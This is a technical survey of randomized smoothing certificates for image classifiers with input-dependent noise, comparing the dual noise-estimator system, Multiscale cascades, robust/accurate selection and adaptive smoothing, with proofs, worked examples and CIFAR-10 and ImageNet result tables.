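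L = (1 + 2ℓρ)/σ_min,

where ρ is a ratio of chi-squared and normal densities. The certified radius is then Φ⁻¹(p_A)/L in the two-class case. For constant noise ℓ is zero, and the formula reduces to the standard one. The bound requires every class probability to stay between a small p_min and 1 − p_min, which rescaling the base classifier's scores ensures. It also requires ρ to fall steadily as p rises over this whole range, which Bergstrom and colleagues checked by plotting it, not by proof.

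This escapes the numerical trouble and allows a learned noise function, but not the dimension limit. In high dimensions 2ρ is close to √(2N), so the radius is about

σ_minΦ⁻¹(p_A)/(1 + ℓ√(2N)).

The same factor √(2N) restricts the noise function of Súkeník and colleagues. Their certificate would apply to this network too, since a function with slope at most ℓ and minimum σ_min is semi-elastic with r = ℓ/σ_min. By the triangle approximation, it would give a radius at least as large, because Bergstrom and colleagues add the two changes in full.

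Their MNIST experiment compares the learned noise with constant levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They report that the learned noise combines the high accuracy of the smaller levels at small radii with the robustness of σ = 1 at large radii, and they describe their certificate as the first to outperform standard smoothing without a memory of past inputs. The stated settings don't support these claims. With ℓ = 0.5, σ_min = 0.65 and p_min = 10⁻⁷, the formula gives L ≈ 34. Φ⁻¹(p_A) can't exceed 5.2, so no image can have a certified radius above about 0.15, yet the reported curves roughly match the σ = 1 curve at large radii.

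The curves would make sense if the trained network hardly varied σ and the radii were computed with its actual slope instead of the stated limit. L would then be close to 1/0.65, and the classifier would behave almost like constant smoothing with σ = 0.65. A constant σ between 0.5 and 1 could also explain results between those of the two baselines, but the paper has no baseline at σ = 0.65.

Limiting the loss of radius on MNIST to 10% would require a slope ℓ below about 0.0026. Two images at a distance of 10 could then differ in σ by at most 0.026, or 4% of the minimum level. The nearest-neighbour function varies about this little on CIFAR-10.

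## Can the noise level change in steps that are themselves certified?

A slowly varying noise function reduces the certified radius because σ changes a little everywhere, including inside the ball around the input. A noise function that changes in steps can avoid this loss, because it takes only a few values and σ is constant within each region of the input space. The system then has to prove how far an input is from the edge of its region. Sun and colleagues train a second network to choose the noise level, and use randomized smoothing to certify its choice.

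### Constant noise inside the ball

Their first theorem assumes exact probabilities. Let x₀ be an input with noise level σ₀, and suppose that σ(x) = σ₀ at every x whose distance from x₀ is less than R_σ. Let R_c = σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A) be the fixed-noise certified radius at x₀. Then the deployed classifier returns the same class as at x₀ for every x whose distance from x₀ is less than both R_σ and R_c.

The proof needs two steps:

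1. If x is closer to x₀ than R_σ, the deployed classifier smooths x with σ₀. Its answer there is the answer of the classifier that smooths every input with σ₀.
2. If x is also closer than R_c, that fixed-noise classifier returns the same class at x as at x₀, by the theorem of Cohen and colleagues.

The preprints that searched for a σ at each test image assumed the first step. Here it follows from R_σ, which the system must establish separately.

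In the earlier example on the line, f returns B between 0.4 and 0.6 and A everywhere else. Suppose the noise level is 0.05 between 0.3 and 0.7, and 1 elsewhere. At 0, R_c is 1.47 but R_σ is only 0.3, so the certified radius is 0.3. At 0.5, R_c is 0.084 and R_σ is 0.2, so the certified radius is 0.084. Both certificates are sound, because the prediction changes at a distance of 0.4 from the first point and about 0.1 from the second.

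The conference version of the theorem also includes points at exactly the smaller of the two distances, where a half-space classifier can produce a tie. In a later revision, Sun and colleagues exclude those points. They also report formalizing all their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

### Adding the failure probabilities

In practice the system estimates both radii by sampling. Suppose R_c is wrong with probability at most α, and R_σ with probability at most β. By the second theorem, the combined certificate is then wrong with probability at most α + β, because it can fail only if at least one of the two radii is wrong. This bound doesn't require the two errors to be independent, so the two certifications may share noise samples.

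Sun and colleagues allow a failure probability of 0.0005 for each radius to keep the total at the usual 0.001. This lowers the ceiling on a certified radius only slightly, from about 3.81σ to 3.79σ with 100,000 samples and from 3.20σ to 3.17σ with the 10,000 samples of their main experiments.

The loss is just as small below the ceiling. Sun and colleagues give examples with σ = 1 and 100,000 samples. If f returns the top class on 99% of the noisy copies, halving the failure probability reduces the radius from 2.2900 to 2.2877. At 60%, the radius falls from 0.2409 to 0.2401. Giving the classifier only a fifth of the total failure probability, 0.0002, reduces the radius at 60% to 0.2391, which is less than 1% below 0.2409.

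The deployed system samples twice for every prediction, once to choose the noise level and once to choose the class. It abstains if the counts are too close at either stage. An attacker inside the certified radius can therefore try to force an abstention at two stages, compared with one in standard smoothing.

### The two stages

On CIFAR-10 the system chooses between three noise levels, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. It certifies an image as follows:

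1. The estimator makes noisy copies of the image with a fixed noise level σ_e = 1.0. A diffusion model removes the noise from each copy, and a ResNet-110, a fairly small image network, assigns the copy one of the three noise levels.
2. The most frequent level becomes σ(x). If p is a lower confidence bound on its probability, R_σ is σ_eΦ⁻¹(p).
3. The classifier makes new copies with noise level σ(x), removes the noise and labels them with a large pretrained network. This gives the class and R_c.
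4. The system returns the class and the smaller radius.

The estimator is itself a smoothed classifier that predicts a noise level instead of a class. It uses the same noise distribution for every input, so the standard theorem applies to it.

Sun and colleagues set σ_e at least as high as the largest candidate because the number of samples also limits R_σ. With σ_e = 0.25 and 10,000 samples, R_σ could never exceed 0.79. An image that gets σ = 1.0 could have an R_c of up to 3.17, but the limit on R_σ would cap its certified radius at 0.79.

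The drawback is that the estimator has to process every image under the strongest noise, at which the pretrained classifier labels only 48% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. This matters less for images that get little noise. At σ = 0.25, R_c is at most 0.79, so R_σ can be the smaller radius only if the estimator's bound p is below about 79%. For an image with σ = 1.0 and R_c = 2 to keep its full radius, p must be at least 97.7%.

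### How the estimator learns which noise level to choose

The theorems hold for any estimator. A badly trained one lowers accuracy and radii, but it can't make a certificate unsound.

To make the training labels, Sun and colleagues use the current classifier to estimate each training image's certified radius at every candidate noise level. They label each image with the level that gives the largest radius. In the conference version, they use only 100 noisy copies per level and discard images whose radius is zero at every level.

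Such labels treat all wrong choices as equally bad, even those that hardly matter. Sun and colleagues compare an image whose radii at the three noise levels are 0, 1.6 and 0 with one whose radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Choosing the wrong level reduces the radius to 0 for the first image, but only by a quarter for the second. They therefore use soft labels, which divide the target among the levels in proportion to exp(R), where R is the radius at each level. The middle level gets a target of 71% for the first image and 36% for the second.

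They also add a consistency loss, which penalizes the estimator for giving different outputs on noisy copies of the same image. The penalty is heavier for images with a large best radius, because those images need a large R_σ.

Soft labels and the consistency loss both make the estimator choose the best noise level less often. But with soft labels, fewer images lose a lot of radius through a bad choice, and with the consistency loss, fewer images have R_σ below R_c. Using both gave the best overall results, so choosing a level that stays the same over a larger ball can matter more than choosing the best level for the image itself.

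After training the estimator, Sun and colleagues finetune the classifier on images with noise at the levels the estimator picks. On CIFAR-10 they then train the estimator again. The whole process takes about 19.5 hours on one graphics card. On ImageNet, making the labels alone took 42 hours on 128 cards, or about 5,400 card-hours, while training the estimator took about 500.

Labels that take less computation may be enough. In tests on CIFAR-10, using 100 noisy copies per level worked almost as well as using 10,000, and so did training on only 20% of the images. Replacing the ResNet-110 with a smaller ResNet-20 or ResNet-56 also made little difference.

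### Does the Lipschitz proof avoid the dimension limit?

Sun and colleagues attribute the flexibility of their noise function to their choice of proof. They write that proofs based on the Neyman-Pearson lemma can't allow a reasonably flexible σ(x), so they use a Lipschitz argument like that of Salman and colleagues instead.

Either proof can supply the second step of the argument above, and the first step uses neither. Súkeník and colleagues point out that when two inputs have the same noise level, the worst-case classifier is the usual half-space, even if σ varies elsewhere. The Neyman-Pearson proof therefore gives the same R_c.

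The limit also applies to a Lipschitz proof when the noise levels differ, as the factor √(2N) in Bergstrom and colleagues' bound shows.

The dual system avoids the limit because its noise is locally constant. Even if σ jumps from 0.25 to 1.0 between two almost identical images, the certified ball around each image stops before the jump, so the system never uses p_A computed on one side to certify a point on the other.

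### The cost at the boundaries

An input that is 0.1 away from a boundary where σ changes gets a certified radius of at most 0.1, however confident the classifier is. This limit applies even if the prediction is the same on both sides of the boundary.

With σ_e = 1, the estimator's bound p must be at least 54% for a radius of 0.1, 69% for 0.5 and 84% for 1.0. If no level gets more than half of the noisy copies, the system can't certify the image. This can easily happen when two levels suit an image about equally well, even though the choice between them hardly affects R_c.

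More candidate levels fit each image better but also create more boundaries. Sun and colleagues tested several sets of candidates on CIFAR-10, using the same pretrained classifier for every set. The entries are certified accuracies in percent.

| Candidate noise levels | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5 | 48.42 | 25.90 | 11.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25, 1.0 | 40.64 | 17.22 | 9.52 | 4.70 | 2.10 |
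| 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 41.28 | 19.85 | 7.62 | 3.54 | 1.83 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 | 35.03 | 15.73 | 6.99 | 3.01 | 1.47 |

Four noise levels did worse than three at every radius. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because the best σ becomes harder to estimate and R_σ becomes too small.

Adding a third noise level lowers certified accuracy in the column for radius 2.0. In the second and third rows, only images with σ = 1.0 can have a radius that large. Constant noise at σ = 1.0 certifies 4.89% of the test images at this radius. The dual system certifies 4.70% when it chooses between 0.25 and 1.0, but only 3.54% when 0.5 is added, because some images then get too little noise or too small an R_σ.

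The lower σ_e of 0.5 helps the first row because its estimator receives clearer images. However, the row's entry at radius 1.5 looks wrong. Only images with σ = 0.5 can count at that radius, so the dual system can't certify more of them than constant noise at 0.5 does with the same classifier. Yet the reported figures are 11.60% for the dual system and 11.22% for constant noise. Sampling noise could explain part of the gap, but the two evaluations may also have differed in some other way.

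A defender could recover some of the radius lost near boundaries by certifying the class at all three noise levels and taking the smallest radius. This works for any noise function that has only a few values. For example, an image with R_σ = 0.1 and fixed-noise radii of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for the same class would get a radius of 0.4. Sun and colleagues don't use this option.

### What the system gains on CIFAR-10

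Sun and colleagues mainly compare the dual system with Multiscale, Jeong and Shin's cascade of fixed-noise classifiers. They report relative gains in certified accuracy for the dual system of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. These equal 6.1, 5.7 and 3.4 percentage points. The table gives the accuracies from the conference version, including those for constant noise levels.

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 2.5 |
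|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant σ = 0.5, pretrained | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 28.58 | 11.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant σ = 1.0, pretrained | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 19.34 | 10.30 | 4.89 | 2.15 |
| Dual, pretrained | 68.34 | 41.28 | 29.01 | 19.85 | 7.62 | 3.54 | 1.83 |
| Multiscale, finetuned | 76.51 | 39.15 | 28.46 | 21.33 | 11.40 | 5.31 | 2.34 |
| Dual, finetuned | 70.53 | 45.27 | 34.15 | 24.68 | 12.46 | 6.65 | 3.14 |

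The finetuned dual system beats Multiscale at every radius in the table except zero, where it is 6 points behind. However, Sun and colleagues finetune the classifier, while Multiscale finetunes the diffusion model. In the revision, Sun and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies to make the labels, and the dual system's accuracies at the three radii rose to 46.55%, 35.42% and 25.75%.

Constant noise is a harder baseline. With the same pretrained classifier, constant noise at σ = 0.5 beats the dual system at every radius up to 1.5, and σ = 1.0 beats it at larger radii. After finetuning, the dual system beats every pretrained constant-noise classifier at radius 1.5 and above, but it still trails σ = 0.5 at 1.25 and below. This comparison favors the dual system, because the constant-noise classifiers in the table aren't finetuned, and finetuning would help them too.

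The dual system is more useful to someone who needs a single classifier for both small and large radii. The only constant level tested that certifies any images beyond radius 1.6 is σ = 1.0, which labels just 48% of images correctly at radius zero. The pretrained dual system labels 68% correctly at radius zero and still certifies a few images at 2.5. A constant level between 0.5 and 1.0 would also be a compromise, but Sun and colleagues don't report one.

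The average certified radius, which equals the area under the certified accuracy curve, gives a rough overall comparison. Estimated from the tabulated accuracies, it is about 0.61 for constant σ = 0.5, 0.54 for the pretrained dual system, 0.58 for Multiscale and 0.63 for the finetuned dual system. Sun, Mao and Vechev criticised this metric themselves in an earlier paper. Still, the estimates suggest that the dual system mostly shifts certified accuracy from small radii to large ones, and that much of the net gain comes from finetuning.

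Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 samples takes 22.58 seconds, 60% longer than the 14.07 seconds of standard smoothing. Multiscale averages 20.21 seconds but can take up to 42.21 for an image that goes through all three stages. A constant-noise classifier could use the same extra time to draw 60% more samples, but at σ = 0.5 this would raise the largest radius it can certify only from 1.60 to about 1.67.

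### ImageNet, and a baseline that changed

For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues use two candidate noise levels, 0.5 and 1.0. The table shows certified accuracy in percent. Multiscale has two rows because the revision replaced its figures.

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant σ = 0.5, pretrained | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Constant σ = 1.0, pretrained | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
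| Dual, pretrained | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Dual, finetuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| Multiscale, conference version | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Multiscale, revision | 72.5 | 44.0 | 27.5 | 19.9 | 14.1 |

The advertised relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 come from the conference figures and correspond to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. In that comparison, the dual system does slightly worse at radius zero and clearly worse at 2.0, where it certifies 17.0% of images and Multiscale certifies 25.2%.

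In the revision, Sun and colleagues take the Multiscale results from Jeong and Shin's own paper, because the public code kept failing with an error. These results are much lower than the earlier ones, and the dual system now does better at every radius in the table. The abstract still gives the old percentages. Jeong and Shin used a different classifier, so the new comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise function, and it remains unclear how the two methods compare on ImageNet.

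Constant noise can again do better. Even after finetuning, the dual system has lower certified accuracy than constant noise with σ = 0.5 at every radius up to 1.5, and lower than with σ = 1.0 at radius 2.0. But it still certifies some inputs at 2.0, where σ = 0.5 certifies none, and it is much more accurate than σ = 1.0 at small radii.

Sun and colleagues published the work at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed conference, and released their code. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated the results.

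### Routing among ready-made classifiers

The proof does not require the same base classifier at every noise level. The system can use a different classifier for each level, and as long as the estimator's choice stays constant near x₀, the system's answer there is that of the chosen classifier. The estimator then sends each image to a classifier specialized for the chosen noise level.

Sun and colleagues tested this with one specialist for σ = 0.25 and one for σ = 1.0. They first used the pretrained classifier at both levels, then replaced it with a finetuned classifier at the low level and a stronger published one at the high level. The stronger pair gave the combined system a better trade-off between accuracy and radius, without the need to train one classifier for all noise levels. However, a new specialist requires retraining the router. For any image, the system can't do better than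 the specialist the router picks.

A smoothed router could also choose between specialists certified by methods other than smoothing, and the final radius would still be the smaller of the router's and the specialist's. Sun and colleagues leave this to future work. Mueller and colleagues had earlier routed images between a standard and a robust network, using a router that they certified without sampling.

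*CertMoE* (2026) also uses certified routing, in mixture-of-experts language models. In these models, a router passes each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *CertMoE* smooths the router by adding randomness to its input. Requiring a perturbed input to select exactly the same experts would be very strict, so *CertMoE* certifies only that the selected experts stay within a somewhat larger pool.

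The same relaxation could allow certificates for images near the boundaries between noise levels. Suppose the estimator with σ_e = 1 returns 0.5 and 1.0 with probability 45% each, and 0.25 with probability 10%. No level has a majority, so the dual system can't certify the image. But the two higher levels have a combined probability of 90%, which the Lipschitz bound keeps above two thirds within a distance of 0.85. Within that distance, at least one of them must be more likely than the 0.25 level. If the classifier returns the same class at both levels, the smallest of 0.85 and the two fixed-noise radii is a sound certificate, provided that the system uses one of the two levels when they tie instead of abstaining. Sun and colleagues haven't tested such a scheme, which would need an extra certification for each additional level in the pool.

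## Can several classifiers with fixed noise be combined instead?

The dual system certifies its choice of noise level before it classifies the image. Other designs combine parts into a prediction, with each part's noise either fixed in advance or accounted for in a fixed budget. Certifying these designs requires proving that an attacker cannot change how the parts combine.

### Starting with the strongest noise

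Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, arrange several fixed-noise classifiers in a cascade, the method that appeared earlier as Multiscale. It classifies an image as follows:

1. Smooth the image with the largest noise level, for example σ = 1.0.
2. If some class has a probability above one half, return it and stop.
3. Otherwise, repeat with the next smaller level.
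4. If no level produces a majority, abstain.

When the system estimates probabilities by sampling, it must also be confident about whether the top class's probability is above or below one half. If the confidence interval contains one half, the system abstains.

The certificate has to rule out two ways an attacker can change the answer. The attacker can destroy the majority at the level where the cascade stopped, or create a majority for a wrong class at a stronger level so that the cascade stops too early.

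Suppose the cascade stops at noise level σ_k with class A, whose probability there is at least p_A. For every stronger level σ_j and every other class c, let q_jc be an upper bound on the probability of c. The cascade then returns A at every point closer to x than the smaller of

σ_kΦ⁻¹(p_A) and the minimum of σ_jΦ⁻¹(1 − q_jc) over all j and c.

The proof applies the Lipschitz bound of Salman and colleagues to each class at each level. Within the first distance, A keeps its majority at σ_k. Within the second, no other class can reach a majority at a stronger level. If A reaches a majority at a stronger level, the cascade stops earlier but still returns A. The weaker levels don't matter because the cascade never reaches them.

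For example, suppose an image gets cat 40% and dog 35% at σ = 1.0, and cat 90% at σ = 0.5. The cascade stops at 0.5 and returns cat. Cat keeps its majority at σ = 0.5 up to a distance of 0.64, but dog could reach a majority at σ = 1.0 at a distance of 0.39, so the certified radius is 0.39. The radius would be the full 0.64 only if dog's probability at σ = 1.0 were at most 26%.

The noise level that produces the answer can change inside this ball. For example, a perturbed copy may stop at 1.0 while the original stops at 0.5. The dimension limit of Súkeník and colleagues doesn't apply here, because the cascade measures the class probabilities at every level that could decide the answer. The cascade also needs no memory of past inputs, because each stage uses the same fixed-noise classifier for every image.

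Jeong and Shin also prove the theorem for stopping thresholds p₀ above one half. The two distances then become σ_k(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p₀)) and σ_j(Φ⁻¹(p₀) − Φ⁻¹(q_jc)). Their printed version takes a minimum with zero where it should take a maximum, so as written it would give a radius of zero to every image that gets past the first level.

### A sound version of the largest-radius rule

In the preprints that searched for σ at each test image, the classifier returned the class with the largest fixed-noise radius. Jeong and Shin show in an appendix how to certify a similar rule when there are only a few noise levels. Their rule computes σΦ⁻¹(p) for every level and class, and returns the class with the highest value. If that value is M, and the highest value of any other class at any level is m, the certified radius is (M − m)/2. Moving the input a distance d changes each value by at most d, so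 the gap between M and m shrinks by at most 2d, and no other class can overtake the returned one within this radius.

In the earlier example on the line, f returns B between 0.4 and 0.6 and A elsewhere. With noise levels 1 and 0.05, the highest value at 0 is 1.47 for A and −0.40 for B, so the certified radius is 0.94, compared with 1.47 from the search. The sound rule also returns A at 0.5, where the search returned B.

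Jeong and Shin report that this rule often certifies larger radii than the cascade when the number of samples is large. They prefer the cascade because the rule has to sample at every noise level for every image and abstains more often when there are few samples.

### What the cascade gained, and on which images

The table shows the 2023 results on CIFAR-10 as certified accuracy in percent and average certified radius (ACR). All rows use the same classifier and finetuned diffusion model, with 10,000 samples per noise level.

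| Noise levels | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90.3 | 61.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.535 |
| 0.5 | 75.1 | 53.3 | 32.5 | 15.3 | 0 | 0.664 |
| 1.0 | 52.6 | 36.7 | 24.9 | 16.1 | 8.8 | 0.577 |
| Cascade of 0.25 and 0.5 | 85.1 | 53.3 | 32.9 | 14.9 | 0 | 0.680 |
| Cascade of all three | 79.6 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 0.645 |

The two-level cascade is 10 points more accurate than constant noise at 0.5 and loses almost no certified accuracy at larger radii. The three-level cascade is 27 points more accurate than constant noise at 1.0. But it has much lower certified accuracy at radii 0.5 and 1.0 than constant noise at 0.5, and a lower ACR.

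On ImageNet, the three-level cascade raised accuracy from 30.6% with constant σ = 1.0 to 69.0%, and to 72.5% with a finetuned diffusion model. At radius 2.0, the reported figures are 12.6% for constant noise and 14.6% for the cascade without finetuning. Only images that stop at σ = 1.0 can have a radius that large, and the cascade treats them the same way constant noise does, so it can't have caused the gain at this radius.

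The cascade mostly fixes errors in which no class gets a majority. With constant σ = 1.0 and the original diffusion model, 43.8% of CIFAR-10 images had no majority class, and 7.6% had a wrong one. In the finished three-level cascade, these shares were 3.6% and 16.8%. Most images without a majority at σ = 1.0 get one at a lower noise level, but a wrong majority ends the cascade before it reaches a level at which the classifier might be right.

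To reduce such errors, Jeong and Shin finetune the diffusion model. When two noisy copies of a training image get the same wrong label, a penalty pushes one of the two outputs away from that label. A second penalty, the squared error against the true label, applies to copies that the classifier labels correctly or without much confidence. The first penalty alone raised accuracy to 83.9%, with an ACR of 0.566. Using both penalties gave the accuracy of 79.6% and ACR of 0.645 in the table.

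The stages' predictions also have to agree. When Jeong and Shin cascaded classifiers trained separately at each noise level, without a shared diffusion model, accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 87.0% for the σ = 0.25 classifier alone.

Jeong and Shin also compared the cascade on CIFAR-10 with smoothing that uses the noise levels Súkeník and colleagues' nearest-neighbour function assigns to the test images. They report that the cascade certifies a much wider range of radii, with a better trade-off between radius and accuracy, but they give only a plot. The result is plausible because the cascade's noise levels differ by a factor of four, while the nearest-neighbour function's levels vary by a few percent.

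### Does the cascade choose too much noise?

Sun and colleagues object that the cascade always uses the largest noise level that can certify the image, which is often larger than the best one. Suppose the correct class has probability 60% at σ = 1.0 and 95% at σ = 0.5. The cascade stops at σ = 1.0 with a radius of 0.25, although the fixed-noise radius at σ = 0.5 would be 0.82.

Raising the threshold p₀ lets such images move on to weaker noise, but it also reduces every radius. With p₀ = 0.7, the image in the example gets a radius of 0.56. Jeong and Shin tested this on CIFAR-10 with the original diffusion model. A threshold of 0.6 raised accuracy from 81.1% to 83.9%, but certified accuracy fell from 37.2% to 34.5% at radius 0.5 and from 21.7% to 16.9% at radius 1.0. So a higher threshold doesn't help at the radii where the cascade does worse than constant noise.

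In 2025, Sun and colleagues reported certified accuracies for the three-level cascade that are 1 to 5 points lower than the original ones. The two groups may have used different classifiers. Compared with the original figures, the finetuned dual system's certified accuracy is still higher at radius 0.5, about the same at 1.0 and lower from 1.5 onwards.

### Selecting between a robust and an accurate network

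The cascade tries to certify every image. *Certify or Predict* (Mueller et al., 2021) instead uses a selector to send each image to a robust network for certification or to an accurate network without guarantees. The selector is either a separate small network or a test of the robust network's entropy, which measures how evenly its output is spread over the classes. Images with low entropy, meaning a confident prediction, go to the robust network.

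To certify an image, the system has to prove that everywhere in a ball around the image, the selector chooses the robust network and the robust network returns the same class. Mueller and colleagues use deterministic proofs, which compute bounds on a network's output over all inputs in the ball. These proofs need no sampling, but they scale poorly to large networks.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, carry the design over to randomized smoothing. They smooth both the selector and the robust network with the same constant σ and run the procedure of Cohen and colleagues on each, with a failure probability of α/2. There are then three cases:

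- If the selector chooses the robust network, the system returns that network's class. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the smaller of the two lower confidence bounds, so it equals the smaller of the two radii.
- If the selector chooses the accurate network, the system runs that network once, without noise, and reports a radius of zero.
- If the selector's vote is too close, the system returns a class only if both networks agree on it, again with a radius of zero. Otherwise it abstains.

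The entropy threshold determines how many images go to the robust network. Horváth and colleagues scale entropy to lie between 0 and 1. The next table gives the 2022 results on 500 ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, in percent except for the ACR.

| Entropy threshold | Sent to the robust network | Accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
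| 0.1 | 45.0 | 80.0 | 32.6 | 28.2 | 0.530 |
| 0.2 | 63.8 | 75.4 | 41.2 | 35.8 | 0.682 |
| 0.3 | 78.0 | 68.8 | 44.4 | 39.2 | 0.744 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 57.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 | 0.800 |

Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.2 raises accuracy by 18 points but reduces certified accuracy by 6 to 8 points. A designer can choose the threshold after training, without running the networks again.

The selection can never certify an image that the robust network alone could not. It improves only the accuracy on unattacked images, and that gain comes from images without certificates. At a threshold of 0.1, the system classifies 80.0% of the photographs correctly but sends only 45.0% to the robust network. The other 55% get no certificate, so an arbitrarily small perturbation might change their classification.

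The cascade improves on this at small radii. With noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5, Jeong and Shin reported a similar accuracy of 76.6% on ImageNet and certified accuracies of 54.6% at radius 0.5 and 39.8% at radius 1.0. At radius 1.5, their certified accuracy was 23.0%, lower than the 30.0% for selection with a threshold of 0.2. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design, because they used a stronger classifier but only 10,000 samples, a tenth as many, and 1.5 is close to the largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify.

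### A first noisy look that shapes the second

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that adapts within a single prediction. It makes a noisy observation of the image, uses the result to select what to examine more closely, and then makes a second noisy observation.

The proof uses differential privacy, a theory of how much a noisy answer computed from a database can reveal about one person's record. Here the image is the database, and the noise has to hide the attacker's perturbation. Lecuyer and colleagues based their early certificate on an older form of the theory. Lyu and colleagues use a newer form that reproduces the larger radius of Cohen and colleagues.

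Suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance r, and the system sees it through Gaussian noise of level σ. Telling the two versions apart is then as hard as telling apart two standard normal distributions whose means differ by μ = r/σ. Further computation on the noisy image cannot make this easier. If the system takes two looks, with μ₁ = r/σ₁ and μ₂ = r/σ₂, the combined value is at most √(μ₁² + μ₂²), even if the first result determines how the system takes the second look. The whole pipeline is therefore as robust as a single look with noise level σ, where

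1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

The certified radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p_A) when there are two classes, with p_A now the probability that the whole pipeline returns A.

The values of 1/σ² for the individual looks can add up to at most 1/σ² for the total noise level. For a total noise level of 0.5, that limit is 4. If two looks share it equally, each gets 2 and needs a noise level of 1/√2, or about 0.707. If the first look uses σ₁ = 1.0, it takes up 1, which leaves 3 for the second, so the second can use a noise level of 1/√3, or about 0.577.

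Splitting the budget between two noisy copies of the image loses no information, because averaging two independent copies at noise level 0.707 gives the same image quality as one copy at 0.5. The attacker can influence the second copy through the first, but the first is noisy and already counted in the budget. The system therefore doesn't need to remember earlier images or limit how fast its choices change with the input.

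### Where the second look gains

Adapting helps only if the first look at the input lets the second one achieve the same certificate with less noise. Lyu and colleagues achieve this for the l∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. If the attacker can change each of d pixel values by up to r, the perturbation can have an l2 length of r√d, which makes certificates for large images small.

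The first look produces a mask with a weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The second look uses the image multiplied by this mask. If the mask removes three quarters of the pixels, the attacker's change to the remaining pixels has at most half the length, so the second look can use half the noise for the same share of the budget. With a total σ of 0.5, the second look's noise level drops from 0.707 to 0.354, and averaging both looks leaves noise of about 0.32 on the remaining pixels instead of 0.5.

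The budget theorem holds for the l2 norm, but masking doesn't help there, because an attacker can put the entire change into the pixels that the mask keeps.

To test the mask, Lyu and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 images at random positions along the edges of larger background pictures. The table shows accuracy in percent on unattacked images for a total σ of 0.5, averaged over three training runs with 200 test images.

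| Side of the picture | Constant noise | Mask fixed after training | Slowly varying noise | Two looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no background) | 63.6 | 64.8 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| 48 | 64.3 | 64.1 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| 64 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 45.1 | 69.9 |
| 96 | 56.6 | 59.5 | 10.8 | 69.8 |

On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the mask has little to remove and brings no clear gain. It helps when the background is large. The slowly varying noise in the table comes from the method of Súkeník and colleagues, whose code Lyu and colleagues ran unchanged. That method's noise grows with the distance to the nearest training images, which increases with image size, so its collapse may be partly due to settings that suited small images.

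The method also did well at detecting slightly open mouths in face photographs. With σ = 0.5, accuracy rose from 91.0% to 94.3%, and certified accuracy at an l∞ radius of 0.004 rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 50.5% at radius 0.001 with σ = 0.5, and from 21.7% to 23.1% at radius 0.005 with σ = 1.0. Ordinary image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, about four times the 0.001 radius, so a certificate at that radius covers no change that an attacker could save in such a file.

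### Many looks, and a budget that the system spends as it goes

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to many steps and also achieves gains in the l2 norm. A diffusion model normally turns pure noise into an image in a series of small steps, each adding some fresh noise. At each step, the method mixes part of the received image into the model's current guess, and the fresh noise helps to hide the attacker's perturbation.

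The noise at each step depends on the results of earlier steps, so the budget can't be divided in advance. A privacy filter instead keeps a running total of the budget used for each pixel. It excludes the received image if using it would push the total over the limit, so the final radius depends only on that limit.

On 250 ImageNet photographs, they compared the method against single-step denoising and an existing method that denoises in many steps without guidance. The table gives the percentage of images that each method classified correctly without abstaining. The last two rows show results from a majority vote over five denoised versions of each noisy sample.

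| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One denoising step | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| Many steps, no guidance, 5 votes | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| Many guided steps, 5 votes | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |

The guided method gains 5 to 8 points over one denoising step at the two higher noise levels. At those levels, it leads the other many-step method by 1.2 and 0.8 points, which correspond to three and two photographs. Shpilevskiy and colleagues do not report certified accuracy at radii above zero.

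The proof also needs a budget limit of 1/σ² per pixel, but the printed algorithm starts with 1/σ. The two are equal at σ = 1.0. This may be only a misprint, but if the experiments followed the printed algorithm, the settings labelled 1.5 and 2.0 gave only as much protection as noise levels of 1.22 and 1.41. The gains at those settings would then partly reflect weaker noise, and any radii computed from the labels would be too large.

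### What adapting costs

| Design | What depends on the image | Computation | Failure probability α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | The noise level that decides the answer | About 1.5 times standard smoothing on average, up to 3 times with three levels | Divided among the levels the image goes through |
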